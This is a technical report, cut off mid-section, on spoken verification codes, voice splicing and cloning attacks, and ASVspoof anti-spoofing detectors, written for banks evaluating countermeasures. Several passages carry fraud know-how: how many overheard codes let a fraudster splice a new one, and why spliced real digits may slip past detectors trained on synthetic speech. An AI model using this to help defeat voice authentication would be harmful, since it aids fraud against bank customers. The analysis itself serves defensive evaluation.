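# Can anti-spoofing detectors catch spliced recordings of a person reading verification codes?

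## How a spoken code check works and how recordings have defeated it

A spoken code check is used to confirm over the telephone that a caller is who they claim to be. The caller reads a short string of digits aloud, and software checks both the digits and the voice. Much of the appeal is that the customer needs only a phone.

A spoken code check is vulnerable because anyone can record a voice. A fraudster with old recordings of the target can cut out the digits and join them into a new code. The fraudster can also use a voice clone, a speech generator that imitates a particular person from a sample of their voice, to say the whole code.

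Researchers have responded by building detectors for faked speech, and since 2015 much of that work has been done for ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The organisers give competing teams the same collection of genuine and faked recordings and compare how well they tell them apart. The 2015 challenge covered computer-generated speech and the 2017 one covered the playback of recordings, as Li, Patil and Evans recount in *Spoofing attacks in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2018). A code assembled from a person's own recorded digits falls somewhere between the two, and on a live call the detector has only a few seconds of telephone audio to analyse. Good results in the challenges therefore do not show whether a detector would catch such a code.

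### One call and its possible errors

Suppose Anna rings her bank. An automated voice asks her to repeat "four, zero, seven, one, seven, three", and she does. Up to three programs then process the recording. A speech recogniser checks that the digits match the prompt. Speaker verification software compares her voice with samples she gave when she enrolled, to decide whether she is who she claims to be. If the bank has installed a countermeasure, it decides whether the speech is genuine or faked, regardless of who is speaking. Genuine speech, which research papers call "bona fide", is unedited and comes from a live person.

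A spoken code check needs a speech recogniser, though some descriptions of voice checks leave it out. According to *Effectiveness in the Realisation of Speaker Authentication*, a system that prompts for digits must verify the text as well as recognise the speaker. Without text verification, any recording of Anna saying anything in roughly the right style might pass.

Speaker verification and the countermeasure are separate checks that are easy to confuse. A stranger speaking live should pass the countermeasure and fail speaker verification. A good recording of Anna should score high on speaker verification because the voice is hers, so the countermeasure has to stop the call.

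Each program produces a score, and the bank picks a threshold that a call must reach. A false rejection is a genuine caller treated as fake, and a false acceptance is a fake treated as genuine. Speaker verification uses the same terms, but there the wrongly accepted caller is an impostor of any kind. ASVspoof papers call a false rejection a "miss" and a false acceptance a "false alarm" because they treat genuine speech, rather than fakes, as the thing to detect.

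Raising the threshold lets in fewer fakes but turns away more genuine callers. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. At that threshold, a countermeasure with an EER of 2% turns away 20 of every 1,000 genuine callers and lets through 20 of every 1,000 fakes. A bank with thousands of honest callers for each fraudster would probably choose a different threshold, but nearly everyone reports the EER, which summarizes a countermeasure's performance in one number.

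An EER also depends on the impostors used in the test. In speaker verification, these are usually other people talking in their own voices. Genoud and Chollet (1999) criticized this in *Deliberate imposture*, noting that large tests showed false acceptance of around 1%, but that most of the impostors in those tests had made no real attempt to fool the system.

### Prompted codes and secret codes

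The bank gave Anna the six digits a moment before she said them. This is called a prompted code. Because the verifier tells the caller which digits to repeat, repeating them correctly does not prove who is calling, and the check depends entirely on the voice.

With a secret code, by contrast, the caller must get the digits from a device, an app or a shared secret, so reading them out shows access to that source. Two relatives who each hold half of a code are using a secret code in this sense.

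The two calls can sound identical, but with a prompted code the bank gives the digits to whoever is on the line, so a fraudster only needs to imitate Anna's voice. With a secret code, the fraudster also needs the digits, because even a flawless imitation of Anna fails if it reads the wrong ones. One way to get them is to trick Anna into reading them out. A fraudster who records her doing so has the current code in her real voice and does not need to splice or clone anything.

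The experiments in the rest of this section concern voices and don't test whether an attacker could learn a secret code. They apply directly to prompted codes, but to secret codes only once the digits have leaked.

### Replay, splice and clone

Replay means playing a recording of the target to the system. Splicing joins pieces cut from different recordings, or from different parts of one recording. Cloning generates new speech in the target's voice. It can also include voice conversion, in which the fraudster says the digits and software changes the voice into the target's. Human mimicry is possible too, but the evidence on it is poor. Evans, Kinnunen and colleagues (2014), in *Speaker Recognition Anti-spoofing*, found that the studies were small and their results contradictory, and suspected that mimics fool human listeners more easily than software.

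The literature does not always distinguish replay from splicing. Evans and colleagues define replay to include joined segments, and Li and colleagues list the best-known joined-digit experiment in their table of replay attacks. This matters when choosing a product, because a countermeasure with good results against "replay" may never have been tested on spliced recordings.

A random prompt stops a fraudster from replaying a whole recording. Six random digits make a million possible codes, so a fraudster with recordings of five earlier codes has about a five-in-a-million chance that the next prompt will match one of them. The bank could get the same protection from any large set of phrases, but digits are short and every customer can say them.

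The prompt helps much less against a splice, and it may even hurt. *Playback attack detection for text-dependent speaker verification over telephone channels* describes prompted systems as more vulnerable to joined digits than systems where each user has a fixed pass-phrase. It also reports that prompted systems make more errors in ordinary use, because they cannot use the speaker's habitual way of saying one phrase.

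A look inside a prompted system makes the sensitivity easier to understand. Maghsoodi, Sameti and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker Recognition with Random Digit Strings Using Uncertainty Normalized HMM-based i-vectors*, built one that works digit by digit. It uses a hidden Markov model for each of the ten digits, meaning a statistical model that treats a sound as a series of stages, each with its own typical acoustics. The models locate where each digit starts and stops. The system then boils each digit down to a short list of numbers, an i-vector, that captures how this speaker says it, and compares that with the i-vector for the same digit from enrolment. The final score is an average:

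S = (1/|D|) × Σ sim(e_d, t_d), summed over the digits d in D

Here D is the set of digits in the call, t_d is the i-vector for digit d in the call, e_d is the average i-vector for that digit from enrolment, and "sim" is a similarity measure. On a standard set of recordings, with five digits per test and three enrolment examples of each digit, the system had an EER of 1.52% for men and 1.77% for women.

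That is good performance against ordinary impostors, but the formula has no term for the transition between one digit and the next. A "seven" cut from an old recording of Anna should therefore add about as much to the sum as a live one. This is an inference from the design, because Maghsoodi and colleagues did not test splices. They say in a footnote that co-articulation, the way neighbouring words alter each other's sounds, makes it harder but not impossible to join recorded words into a random sequence. For example, the end of "seven" differs slightly before "one" and before "three" because the mouth is already moving toward the next word. Early work on detecting splices looked for irregularities at such joins. Maghsoodi and colleagues also state that random prompts give no immunity to speech synthesis or voice conversion.

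### The attacks of 1999

Splicing is one of the oldest measured attacks on speaker verification. In *Vulnerability in speaker verification*, Lindberg and Blomberg (1999) studied a worst case, an impostor who knows a great deal about both the target and the system. They tried three technical attacks: joined pieces of the target's own speech, a re-synthesised version of the target's speech, and diphone synthesis, which builds words from recorded transitions between sounds.

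The verification system used hidden Markov models and expected known text. Its threshold was set at the equal error rate (EER) for ordinary impostors, who used their own voices. As Evans and colleagues summarise the results, splicing together recordings of the target saying the digits raised false acceptance at that same threshold from 1% to 89% for men and from 5% to 100% for women.

Li and colleagues list only two target speakers, and Alegre, Janicki and Evans give the same number in *Re-assessing the threat of replay spoofing attacks against automatic speaker verification*. Because the results are split by sex, each figure presumably comes from one person. The 89% therefore shows how one man's digits fared against one system, but hardly anything about how much results would vary across customers, phones or years. Still, a jump from 1% to 89% is far too large to be luck. I think it is solid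 evidence for the modest claim that speaker verification with no countermeasure cannot be relied on to stop spliced digits.

The later and larger study by Alegre and colleagues had a similar result, though it used whole recordings and minutes of telephone conversation, with no digit codes. They simulated playback through a smartphone loudspeaker in an office and tested it against six speaker verification systems. The most accurate system had an EER of about 3% against ordinary impostors. At the threshold where it rejected 3% of genuine speakers, it accepted 81% of the replayed recordings, or 93% without score normalisation. It also accepted 30% of synthetic speech, or 44% without normalisation. Better speaker verification had not protected against recordings, which makes sense because the recorded voice is the genuine speaker's.

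Genoud and Chollet worked with smaller pieces than digits. They took recorded sentences from the target, used a speech recogniser to line up the sounds, and joined individual phonemes (the separate sounds that make up words) into the target's password. If joining phonemes works, the fraudster doesn't need a recording of the target saying "seven", only recordings that contain its sounds. However, this method requires many more joins, and the speech can sound wrong at each one.

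The third experiment of that year used no recorded pieces in the final audio. Masuko, Hitotsumatsu and colleagues, in *On the Security of HMM-Based Speaker Verification Systems Against Imposture*, attacked a text-prompted system with synthetic speech. They had recordings of 20 Japanese men, and treated ten as customers and ten as impostors. For each attempt the system computed

L(s) = log P(O | λ_s) − log P(O | λ_all)

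where O is the incoming speech, λ_s is a model of customer s saying the prompted text, and λ_all is a model of speakers in general saying it. A high value means that the speech fits this customer much better than it fits people at large. Human impostors never got through. Genuine customers failed 7.2% or 9.8% of the time, depending on the version of the system.

Masuko and colleagues then adapted a speech synthesiser to each customer. Using a single sentence of each customer's speech raised false acceptance from 0%, the rate without adaptation, to over 70%. The synthetic speech was still crude. The synthesiser used noise in place of the buzz of the vocal cords, even for vowels, so the result must have sounded something like a whisper. The scores of synthetic and genuine speech overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

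The exact figure deserves less weight because the synthesiser and the verification system used the same phonemes and phoneme sequences, which Masuko and colleagues themselves called possibly unrealistic. They also left out the step that checks the words, but the synthesiser produced the right words by design, so a word check would probably not have stopped the attack.

In Li and colleagues' tables, Lindberg and Blomberg's 1999 attacks reached 90–100% false acceptance with joined digits but only 39% with synthetic speech. Comparing these attacks is a little risky, but joined pieces of a real voice worked better than an artificial voice at the time. Synthesis has improved enormously since, so the ranking may well have changed.

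### How quickly the digits run out

A splice needs the right digits, so it is worth asking how many recorded codes a fraudster would have to hold. Assume that the system draws each digit at random, independently of the others. The chance that a given digit, say 8, has not come up in n draws is 0.9^n. The average number of different digits heard is then

10 × (1 − 0.9^n)

One six-digit code gives n = 6 and an average of 4.7 digits. Two codes give 7.2, and five give 9.6.

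At first, the average overstates how well the fraudster can do, because he can't assemble a code if even one of its digits is missing. The last column below gives the chance that a new random six-digit code contains only digits the fraudster has already heard.

| Six-digit codes heard | Different digits heard, on average | Chance that a new code uses only those digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.6% |
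| 2 | 7.2 | 18% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 44% |
| 5 | 9.6 | 81% |

Five overheard codes give an attacker who splices whole digits nearly enough material to answer any new code, while one is nearly useless. The attacker's chances also depend on how many prompts they can get. Someone with recordings of exactly seven of the ten digits can answer about 12% of random six-digit codes (0.7^6), so if the system offers a fresh prompt on every call, they will fairly soon get one they can answer.

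The benefit of longer codes is limited because each one also gives more digits to anyone who records it. The table also assumes that the fraudster hears only codes, but people often read out phone numbers, dates and prices too. *Effectiveness in the Realisation of Speaker Authentication* describes a design in which every customer enrols by saying all the digits from zero to nine, so a recording of that one session contains all ten.

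A recorded digit may not be usable in a splice. Two recordings may differ in loudness, background noise, pitch or phone line, and splicing them together carries over all of those differences. The arithmetic therefore shows how many recorded digits are available, not how likely a splice is to succeed.

### What fraudsters have done so far

Public evidence of fraud with faked voices is mostly about clones, and mostly about clones that deceived a human being.

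The case closest to a spoken check comes from Britain. In *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims’ voices cloned*, National Trading Standards, a consumer-protection body, warns about calls that pose as "lifestyle surveys" to collect personal, health and financial details. Criminals then use AI clones of the victims' voices to simulate consent to direct debits, deceiving legitimate businesses and financial providers. The Independent's *Listen* (2026) adds that the fake recordings serve as "proof" that the victim gave permission.

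This use of a voice recording as authorisation is close to the subject of this report, but the warning does not mention spoken codes or automatic speaker verification. It also gives no count of cloned voices. News reports tend to repeat a figure of nearly 21 million blocked calls in six months, but that figure covers scam calls in general.

Some coverage confuses splicing with voice cloning. The trade publication Credit Strategy described a clone in terms that suggest splicing, as a digital copy of the voice "stitched together" from harvested fragments of speech and data. Either method could in principle produce a short recording of somebody agreeing to a payment, and a victim would have no way to tell which was used.

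The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related fraud separately. The bureau published it on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The report attributes more than $893 million in losses across 22,364 complaints to AI-related schemes. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, analysts applied the AI label only to complaints that mentioned AI, so the total omits victims who never suspected a clone and may include some who wrongly blamed AI.

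Only a small part of the money clearly involves voices. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million. Fake payment requests to businesses account for about $30 million, which includes AI-written emails as well as cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives a little over $5 million for "distress scams", in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. None of these categories separates out attacks on automated voice checks, so the report doesn't show whether such attacks are rare or just uncounted.

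Individual cases fit the same pattern. In September 2026 TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* reported the loss of €95 million at Fideuram, an Italian private bank. The bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*. The clone had to convince a person, not a detector. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a much smaller loss, in which a 67-year-old man in Kolkata sent Rs 95,990 to a caller with the voice of an acquaintance.

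There appears to be no published case of a fraudster passing a spoken code check with joined recorded digits. This is only weak evidence that the checks are safe, because a bank has little reason to publicise such a failure, and a splice that worked would appear in the call records as a successful login by the customer. Without a published case, concern about splices rests on experiments, chiefly one from 1999 with two target speakers, and on reasoning about how prompted systems score digits.

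A simpler explanation for the silence is that fraudsters may not need to splice. Splicing requires recordings of particular digits that match well enough to sit side by side, whereas cloning requires only a sample of the voice saying anything. Masuko and colleagues needed one sentence in 1999, and current cloning tools can work from a few seconds of speech. The victim of a survey call supplies far more than that without saying a number. The clone can then produce any code, including digits nobody has recorded, with plausible transitions between them, so the table of digit reuse doesn't apply.

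This makes cloning the more pressing threat for a bank, and a countermeasure that missed clones would be a poor purchase even if it detected joins well. Splices remain a separate problem because every digit in them is the customer's real speech, so a detector that has learned the traces of speech generators may find none.

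## Detecting synthetic speech with ASVspoof countermeasures

A bank that asks how well a countermeasure works is often given an error rate from one of the ASVspoof challenges. That figure means little unless the bank knows which edition it comes from, because the organisers changed the attacks, sound quality and scoring between editions. Apart from replayed recordings, the challenges have concentrated on computer-generated speech, so they cover codes read by a cloned voice much better than codes spliced together from real recordings.

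### Five editions

ASVspoof grew out of a special session at a speech conference in 2013, and its organisers have run five challenges since. In the table below, text-to-speech means software that reads text aloud in the target's voice, and a codec is software that compresses audio for storage or transmission.

| Edition | Attacks | Channel | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion | Studio recordings | EER |
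| 2017 | Replay | Playback into a microphone | EER |
| 2019 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, replay | Studio recordings fed in directly; simulated rooms for replay | Cost of errors for countermeasure and speaker verification together |
| 2021 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, replay | Telephone and internet calls; compressed audio; real rooms for replay | The same joint cost; EER for compressed audio posted online |
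| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, adversarial attacks | Home recordings, some sent through codecs or a phone line | Cost of errors, for the countermeasure alone and for a joint check |

The 2019 edition separated two scenarios. In "logical access", the fake enters the system as a digital signal without passing through a loudspeaker. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) give telephone banking as an example in *ASV spoof 2019*. In "physical access", somebody plays a recording to a microphone that the system's owner controls, such as one on a warehouse door. A fraudster phoning a bank can feed the fake in digitally or play it into the handset, so the attack can resemble either scenario.

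ASVspoof also changed its scoring in 2019. An EER counts every missed fake equally, but a fake that speaker verification would have rejected anyway does less harm than one it would have accepted. The new metric accounted for this by scoring each countermeasure together with a fixed speaker verification system.

For the 2021 edition, the organisers sent genuine and faked speech over real telephone and internet-call networks, according to the evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021). They supplied no matched training data, so teams could not train on the same kind of audio. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, still found results on generated speech close to those of earlier editions. For the task on audio posted online, the organisers' later review of 54 teams, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), found that detectors had some resilience to compression but did not generalise well to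 speech from other source collections.

### Whether any edition included spliced words

No edition of ASVspoof appears to have included a splice of genuine words. The 2015 edition covered only generated speech. The 2019 replays were whole recorded attempts, and none of the 19 generated attacks listed that year or the 32 listed for ASVspoof 5 joins recorded words. A splice would not count as a fake in ASVspoof 5, because *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) defines fakes as speech generated with text-to-speech or voice conversion.

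The closest ASVspoof attack to splicing recorded codes is an older kind of text-to-speech that appeared in ASVspoof 2015, 2019 and 5. It builds sentences from diphones, the recorded transitions between sounds that were also used in one of the 1999 attacks. The software, MaryTTS, searches a person's recordings for the best sequence of pieces. It penalises pieces that fit the wanted sound and intonation badly, and neighbouring pieces whose spectrum or pitch differs where they meet. Pieces that were already side by side in a recording stay together, so an entire word could in principle survive uncut. This would happen only by chance, because the organisers drew their texts at random from a general collection and nobody set out to build digit strings.

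The 2019 organisers expected this attack to be hard to detect because joined waveforms preserve the short-term acoustic features of natural speech. Their expectation had some support, since the same method had been the hardest attack to detect in 2015. A digit splice keeps much longer pieces of natural speech and has far fewer joins, only five in a six-digit code, so the same concern should apply even more strongly. The method returned in ASVspoof 5 as attack A19, and results varied greatly between kinds of detector.

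### From waveform to score

If a fraudster rings Anna's bank and uses a clone of her voice to say "four, zero, seven, one, seven, three", the countermeasure receives the recording as a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 samples per second, four seconds of speech make 64,000 numbers. The ASVspoof 5 organisers' two baseline detectors take inputs of exactly this length, according to their first report on the challenge, *ASVspoof 5* (2024).

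Many detectors begin by turning the samples into features. They cut the recording into short overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measure how much energy each frame has at each frequency. These measurements form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical. Each frame is one column, so Anna's four-second recording becomes about 400 columns.

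Cepstral coefficients boil each column down further. A bank of M filters sums the energy in M frequency bands, and the software then computes

c_k = Σ log(E_m) × cos(πk(m − ½)/M), summed over m = 1 to M

where E_m is the energy in band m. The coefficients with a small k describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends largely on the speaker's mouth and throat. Those with a larger k describe finer ripples. Speech recognisers usually crowd the filters towards low frequencies, as human hearing does. Countermeasures often space them evenly instead, which keeps more detail near the top of the spectrum.

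A classifier then turns the features into a verdict. A light convolutional neural network, or LCNN, treats the features as an image. It slides small pattern detectors across the image, pairs their outputs and keeps only the larger of each pair, which keeps the network small. The ASVspoof 5 organisers used an LCNN working on evenly spaced cepstral coefficients as one of their detectors while preparing their attacks.

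RawNet2, one of the two baselines, takes raw audio samples as input instead of hand-designed features. Twenty fixed filters split the sound into frequency bands. Six blocks then filter the result further, each adding a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next, condenses the sequence into a single vector, and the last layers turn that vector into a score.

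AASIST, the other baseline, begins with much the same filtering but arranges the result as two networks of linked points, one for frequency ranges and one for moments in time. Attention layers calculate how much weight each point should give to other points in both networks. In principle, this helps detect oddities that show up only in combination, such as a band of noise that stays too steady while the vowels around it change. AASIST is small by current standards, with about 300,000 parameters.

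Both baselines learn from labelled examples. During training, software adjusts the parameters to reduce a weighted cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ w_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

Here y_i is 1 for a genuine recording and 0 for a fake, p_i is the network's estimate of the probability that the recording is genuine, and w_i is a weight. Before weighting, a genuine recording with p = 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The weights matter because the ASVspoof 5 training set has almost nine fakes for every genuine recording, and without them a network could be right about 90% of the time by calling everything fake.

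On Anna's line, the detector returns one score for the whole code, and a higher score means the recording is more likely to be genuine. The score does not show which digit sounded wrong, and it may not behave like a probability even when it lies between 0 and 1.

### What a self-supervised front end changes

The detectors above learn what human speech sounds like from the challenge's own small training set. A self-supervised front end is a large network that has already learned this from huge amounts of speech, none of which has to be labelled genuine or fake. Its developers hide parts of the speech and train the network to predict what is missing. The best-known examples are wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. A newer one, w2v-BERT 2.0, has about 600 million parameters and was trained on 4.5 million hours of speech.

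*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that adds a few simple components to w2v-BERT 2.0. The w2v-BERT 2.0 front end turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A pooling step then calculates each feature's weighted average and weighted standard deviation over time. The standard deviation measures how much the feature varies during the utterance. A small classifier converts these statistics into a probability that the speech is fake.

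*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard for speech detectors, provides a fairly clean comparison of detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 data and tested on ASVspoof 5 recordings. AASIST had an EER of 35.5% when working on the raw waveform and 16.2% with a wav2vec 2.0 front end. Both versions were below 1% on the 2019 test recordings. The front end therefore made little difference on fakes like those in training but a large one on unfamiliar fakes, presumably because of how much genuine speech it had already processed.

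An EER of 16% would still be too high to be useful to a bank, and a better front end alone cannot fix that. Lin and colleagues kept their architecture fixed and changed only the training. Their EER on ASVspoof 5 was 17.8% when they distorted the training audio with a standard method, and fell to 1.4% when they used a much wider range of distortions, including room echo, background noise, telephone codecs and lost packets.

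They also kept the improved training and swapped the network. AASIST alone had an EER of 15.9%, while detectors with a self-supervised front end ranged from 1.4% to 7.9%. The 7.9% came from the largest front end they tried, which has nearly a billion parameters. A bank can therefore learn little from a vendor's statement that its product "uses wav2vec" unless it also knows what audio the vendor trained it on.

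### The traces that detectors learn

Most speech generators first produce a description of the speech, often a spectrogram, which a vocoder then turns into a waveform. Vocoders leave small irregularities that people seldom notice. Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, describe the traces of synthesis as often being local disturbances at high frequencies. Narrowband calls carry nothing above 4 kHz, so a telephone check may miss these traces.

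The irregularities also vary from one vocoder to another, which is one reason for testing on unfamiliar attacks. The 17 systems that produced the 2019 attacks used a wide range of waveform generators, from simple signal processing to neural networks. One system added a final network to make its output resemble natural speech.

A very accurate detector's mistakes give some idea of what it depends on. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran their company's detector on SpeechFake, a large multilingual collection. It missed 2 of 434,878 text-to-speech recordings, but 635 of 12,601 recordings (5%) that a vocoder called BigVGAN had rebuilt from speech. Rebuilding keeps the words and the speaker and leaves few artefacts.

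The difference suggests that text-to-speech is detectable through more than its vocoder, perhaps through rhythm and intonation too. A recording closer to natural speech gives a detector fewer cues, which would also fit the trouble detectors had with diphone joins in 2015.

Detectors can also learn differences between genuine and faked recordings that have nothing to do with synthesis. In some earlier ASVspoof collections, a network could score well by exploiting such differences. A countermeasure that relied on the length of silences, for example, could do well in the challenge but fail on real calls. In *ASVspoof 5*, the paper that describes the new collection, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce mismatches in peak loudness, total length, and the length of the silence before and after the speech.

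### How the organisers built ASVspoof 5

Earlier editions of ASVspoof mainly used recordings of about 100 speakers in a sound-treated studio. ASVspoof 5 has nearly 2,000 speakers, volunteers who read public-domain audiobooks in English on their own equipment at home or in an office. The variety of rooms and microphones is much closer to what a bank receives from its customers, although the speech is still read prose. The source recordings run for 10 to 20 seconds, several times as long as it takes to read a six-digit code aloud.

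| Part | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Faked recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

No speaker or attack appears in more than one part, so a team could not succeed by memorising voices or the peculiarities of eight generators.

The ASVspoof 5 organisers made the fakes in stages with outside experts in speech generation. One group built the training attacks, which the organisers used to train stand-in detectors and a stand-in speaker verification system. A second group then built the development and evaluation attacks and could test its clones against the stand-ins, adjusting the generators to fool them better. Earlier organisers had checked only that their fakes deceived speaker verification. The new fakes are in that respect a harder and more realistic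 test, since a determined fraudster would also test fakes before using them.

The amount of speech used to make each clone also varied. In one setting, the generator had about 10 seconds from the same session as the target's enrolment recording, to imitate an attacker who had secretly recorded the target using the system. A second used about 30 seconds from elsewhere, as if from a short clip online, and a third used about 20 minutes. A fraudster who kept Anna talking on a fake survey call could easily collect as much speech as the first two settings used.

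Of the 16 evaluation attacks, six are text-to-speech and three are voice conversion. The other seven are adversarial attacks, which add distortion to fake speech to mislead the countermeasure, the speaker verification system or both.

Teams could enter ASVspoof 5 under closed or open conditions. In the closed condition, they had to train their countermeasures only on the official training set. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and self-supervised front ends, provided that no speakers or recordings overlapped with the evaluation set. The organisers split the contest because the front ends made comparisons unfair, and because many of them had been trained on the public audiobooks that ASVspoof 5's recordings came from.

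### The results of 2024

Wang and colleagues' results paper covers 53 teams, while the first report gives a count of 54. The fake-detection results below are for the whole evaluation set, and the joint-check results are for a subset that excludes codecs telephones do not use.

| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Best closed entry | Best open entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake detection alone | EER | 29.12% | 8.61% | 2.59% |
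| Speaker and fake check together | Minimum cost | 0.5741 | 0.2814 | 0.0756 |

The baselines, AASIST and RawNet2, did badly even though both had performed well in earlier editions of ASVspoof. In the closed condition, 27 entries detected fakes better than the stronger baseline, and the leading entries used spectrograms or raw waveforms with conventional classifiers. In the open condition, the leading entries used wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, and the best equal error rate (EER) was more than two-thirds lower than in the closed condition.

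The joint check is the more relevant task for a bank, because the system must accept Anna and refuse both a stranger and a fake. The organisers score it with the min a-DCF, a weighted sum of three error rates: real customers refused, other people accepted and fakes accepted. The weights reflect how often each kind of call occurs and how much harm each error does. A perfect system would score 0, and a system that accepted every caller would score 1. The best closed entry scored 0.28, which means its errors did a little over a quarter as much weighted harm as having no check. The best open entry scored 0.07, according to the results paper.

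Many combinations of errors give the same cost. With the challenge's weights, a system would reach about 0.076 if it refused 2% of real customers and accepted 4.4% of both strangers and fakes. It could reach the same figure by refusing fewer customers and accepting more fakes. "Min" means that the organisers chose the best threshold for each entry afterwards, using the correct answers, whereas a bank has to choose its threshold beforehand.

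For comparison, the organisers' speaker verification system scored 0.69 with no working countermeasure. Its EER was about 5% when the only impostors were other people, so the poor score was due almost entirely to fakes.

The low detection costs also required many models. The winning open entry combined 12 countermeasures with one speaker verification system. A bank that copied it would have to run all 13 systems while Anna waited on the line, or use fewer and lose some accuracy.

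After the challenge, the organisers invited the five leading teams in the open condition for fake detection to run their systems again, and four agreed. On a subset of 3,000 genuine and 3,000 faked recordings from ASVspoof 5, their systems had equal error rates (EERs) of 3.30%, 3.37%, 4.23% and 4.33%. EERs were generally above 10% on other collections, so the lower figures do not represent performance on speech in general.

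The hardest attack for open-condition entries to detect was a ready-made copy of YourTTS, a free voice-cloning program that needs only a short sample of the target. The newest generators were not always the hardest to detect, and closed-condition entries did best against two modern cloning systems that also work from short samples. A bank therefore cannot rank its risks by how impressive a generator sounds, and an average over 16 attacks can hide one that often gets through.

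### Results published since

Detection of generated speech has improved quickly. In September 2025, the best commercial detector in Dowerah and colleagues' comparison, made by Whispeak, had an equal error rate (EER) of 9.92% on ASVspoof 5. By November 2026, the same leaderboard listed 0.71% for Whispeak's second version and 0.38% for the leader, Modulate's VELMA-2. Lin and colleagues reached 1.405% in July 2026 using only openly available training data.

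Selvarajan and colleagues obtained the lowest figure, 0.14%, in November 2026 with ARCAS 290M, a detector from the company Neural Defend. They scored all 680,774 evaluation recordings with a single fixed model. It missed 302 fakes, or about 6 in 10,000, and flagged 219 genuine recordings, or about 16 in 10,000. Nearly half of the missed fakes came from YourTTS, the attack that the 2024 teams had also found hardest to detect.

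These results are not fully comparable with the 2024 ranking. The challenge restricted training data and allowed each team one submission on the full evaluation set. The recordings and their labels are now public, so later developers can test as often as they like and need not follow the old training rules. Even so, the drop from 2.59% to 0.14% is large, and ARCAS also had low error rates on several other collections of whole-file synthetic speech. A bank choosing a countermeasure for clones in late 2026 should expect far better performance than that of the ASVspoof 5 winners.

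In the same company's tests, however, accuracy was lowest on partial fakes, which mix genuine and synthetic speech. They made up two of the eight test collections that include genuine speech. Partial fakes contain some synthetic speech for a detector to pick up, whereas a splice of real digits contains none.

Progress on the joint check has been slower. In October 2026, Farhadipour and colleagues reported a minimum cost of 0.092 on ASVspoof 5, with an EER of 3.60% for the countermeasure. The 2024 winner's minimum cost of 0.0756 was slightly better and appears to still be the best published joint result.

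Their contribution is more in efficiency. They keep one copy of w2v-BERT 2.0 unchanged and give each task its own small set of "prompts", learned vectors that steer the shared network towards either the speaker's identity or signs of synthesis. Only about 7 million parameters need training. This is more practical for a bank than a dozen separate countermeasures, although the shared network still has to process each call twice.

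Training data also matters. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (January 2026) describes a system trained on a different collection, SpoofCeleb. The system's cost was 0.0375 on SpoofCeleb and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

### What counts as "spoofed" speech

All of these error rates depend on somebody having labelled each recording as genuine or fake, and that distinction has become hard to make, mainly because of neural codecs. An ordinary codec discards details that listeners are unlikely to miss, whereas a neural codec reduces speech to a compact code and uses a network to generate a new waveform from it, much as a vocoder does. Wang and colleagues point out in the results paper that genuine speech passed through a neural codec can have artefacts resembling those of a voice clone. They add that software for cleaning up noisy speech might have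 the same effect.

ASVspoof 5 contains genuine recordings that the organisers passed through the neural codec Encodec, and these keep the label "genuine". Other collections label recordings rebuilt by neural codecs as "fake". CodecFake, which Lin and colleagues used in training, has more than 600,000 of these. Two recordings could therefore undergo nearly the same processing and carry opposite labels.

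The disagreement matters for ordinary calls. If Anna's phone or calling app used a neural codec or a speech enhancer, her live voice could reach the bank with traces of synthesis. A countermeasure that treated every such trace as fraud would reject her, but one that learned to ignore them might also ignore some of the evidence of a clone. The organisers conclude that vocoder traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and that the definition of spoofed speech needs to change.

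ASVspoof tests for attacks like a clone saying Anna's code, and the 2026 results are good evidence that current detectors can catch many such clones, at least in longer recordings of read English. A spliced code is harder to classify as an attack because it is made of human speech. A detector that had learned only to separate generated speech from human speech could correctly give it a high score, and the bank could then let a fraudster in.

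A detector could catch the splice only from the joins and mismatches between digits, or from the sound of a loudspeaker if the fraudster played the recording into a phone.

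## Detecting a recording played back to the phone

A fraudster who has joined Anna's recorded digits into a new code has to get the sound into the call. The simplest way is to play it from a loudspeaker near a handset. The loudspeaker and the room change the sound, whether the words are real, cloned or spliced.

### What playback adds to a voice

When Anna speaks live, her voice crosses a few centimetres of air and reaches one microphone. A recording goes through more stages. Alegre and colleagues write the played-back signal as

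y(t) = x(t) ∗ mic(t) ∗ a(t) ∗ spk(t) ∗ b(t)

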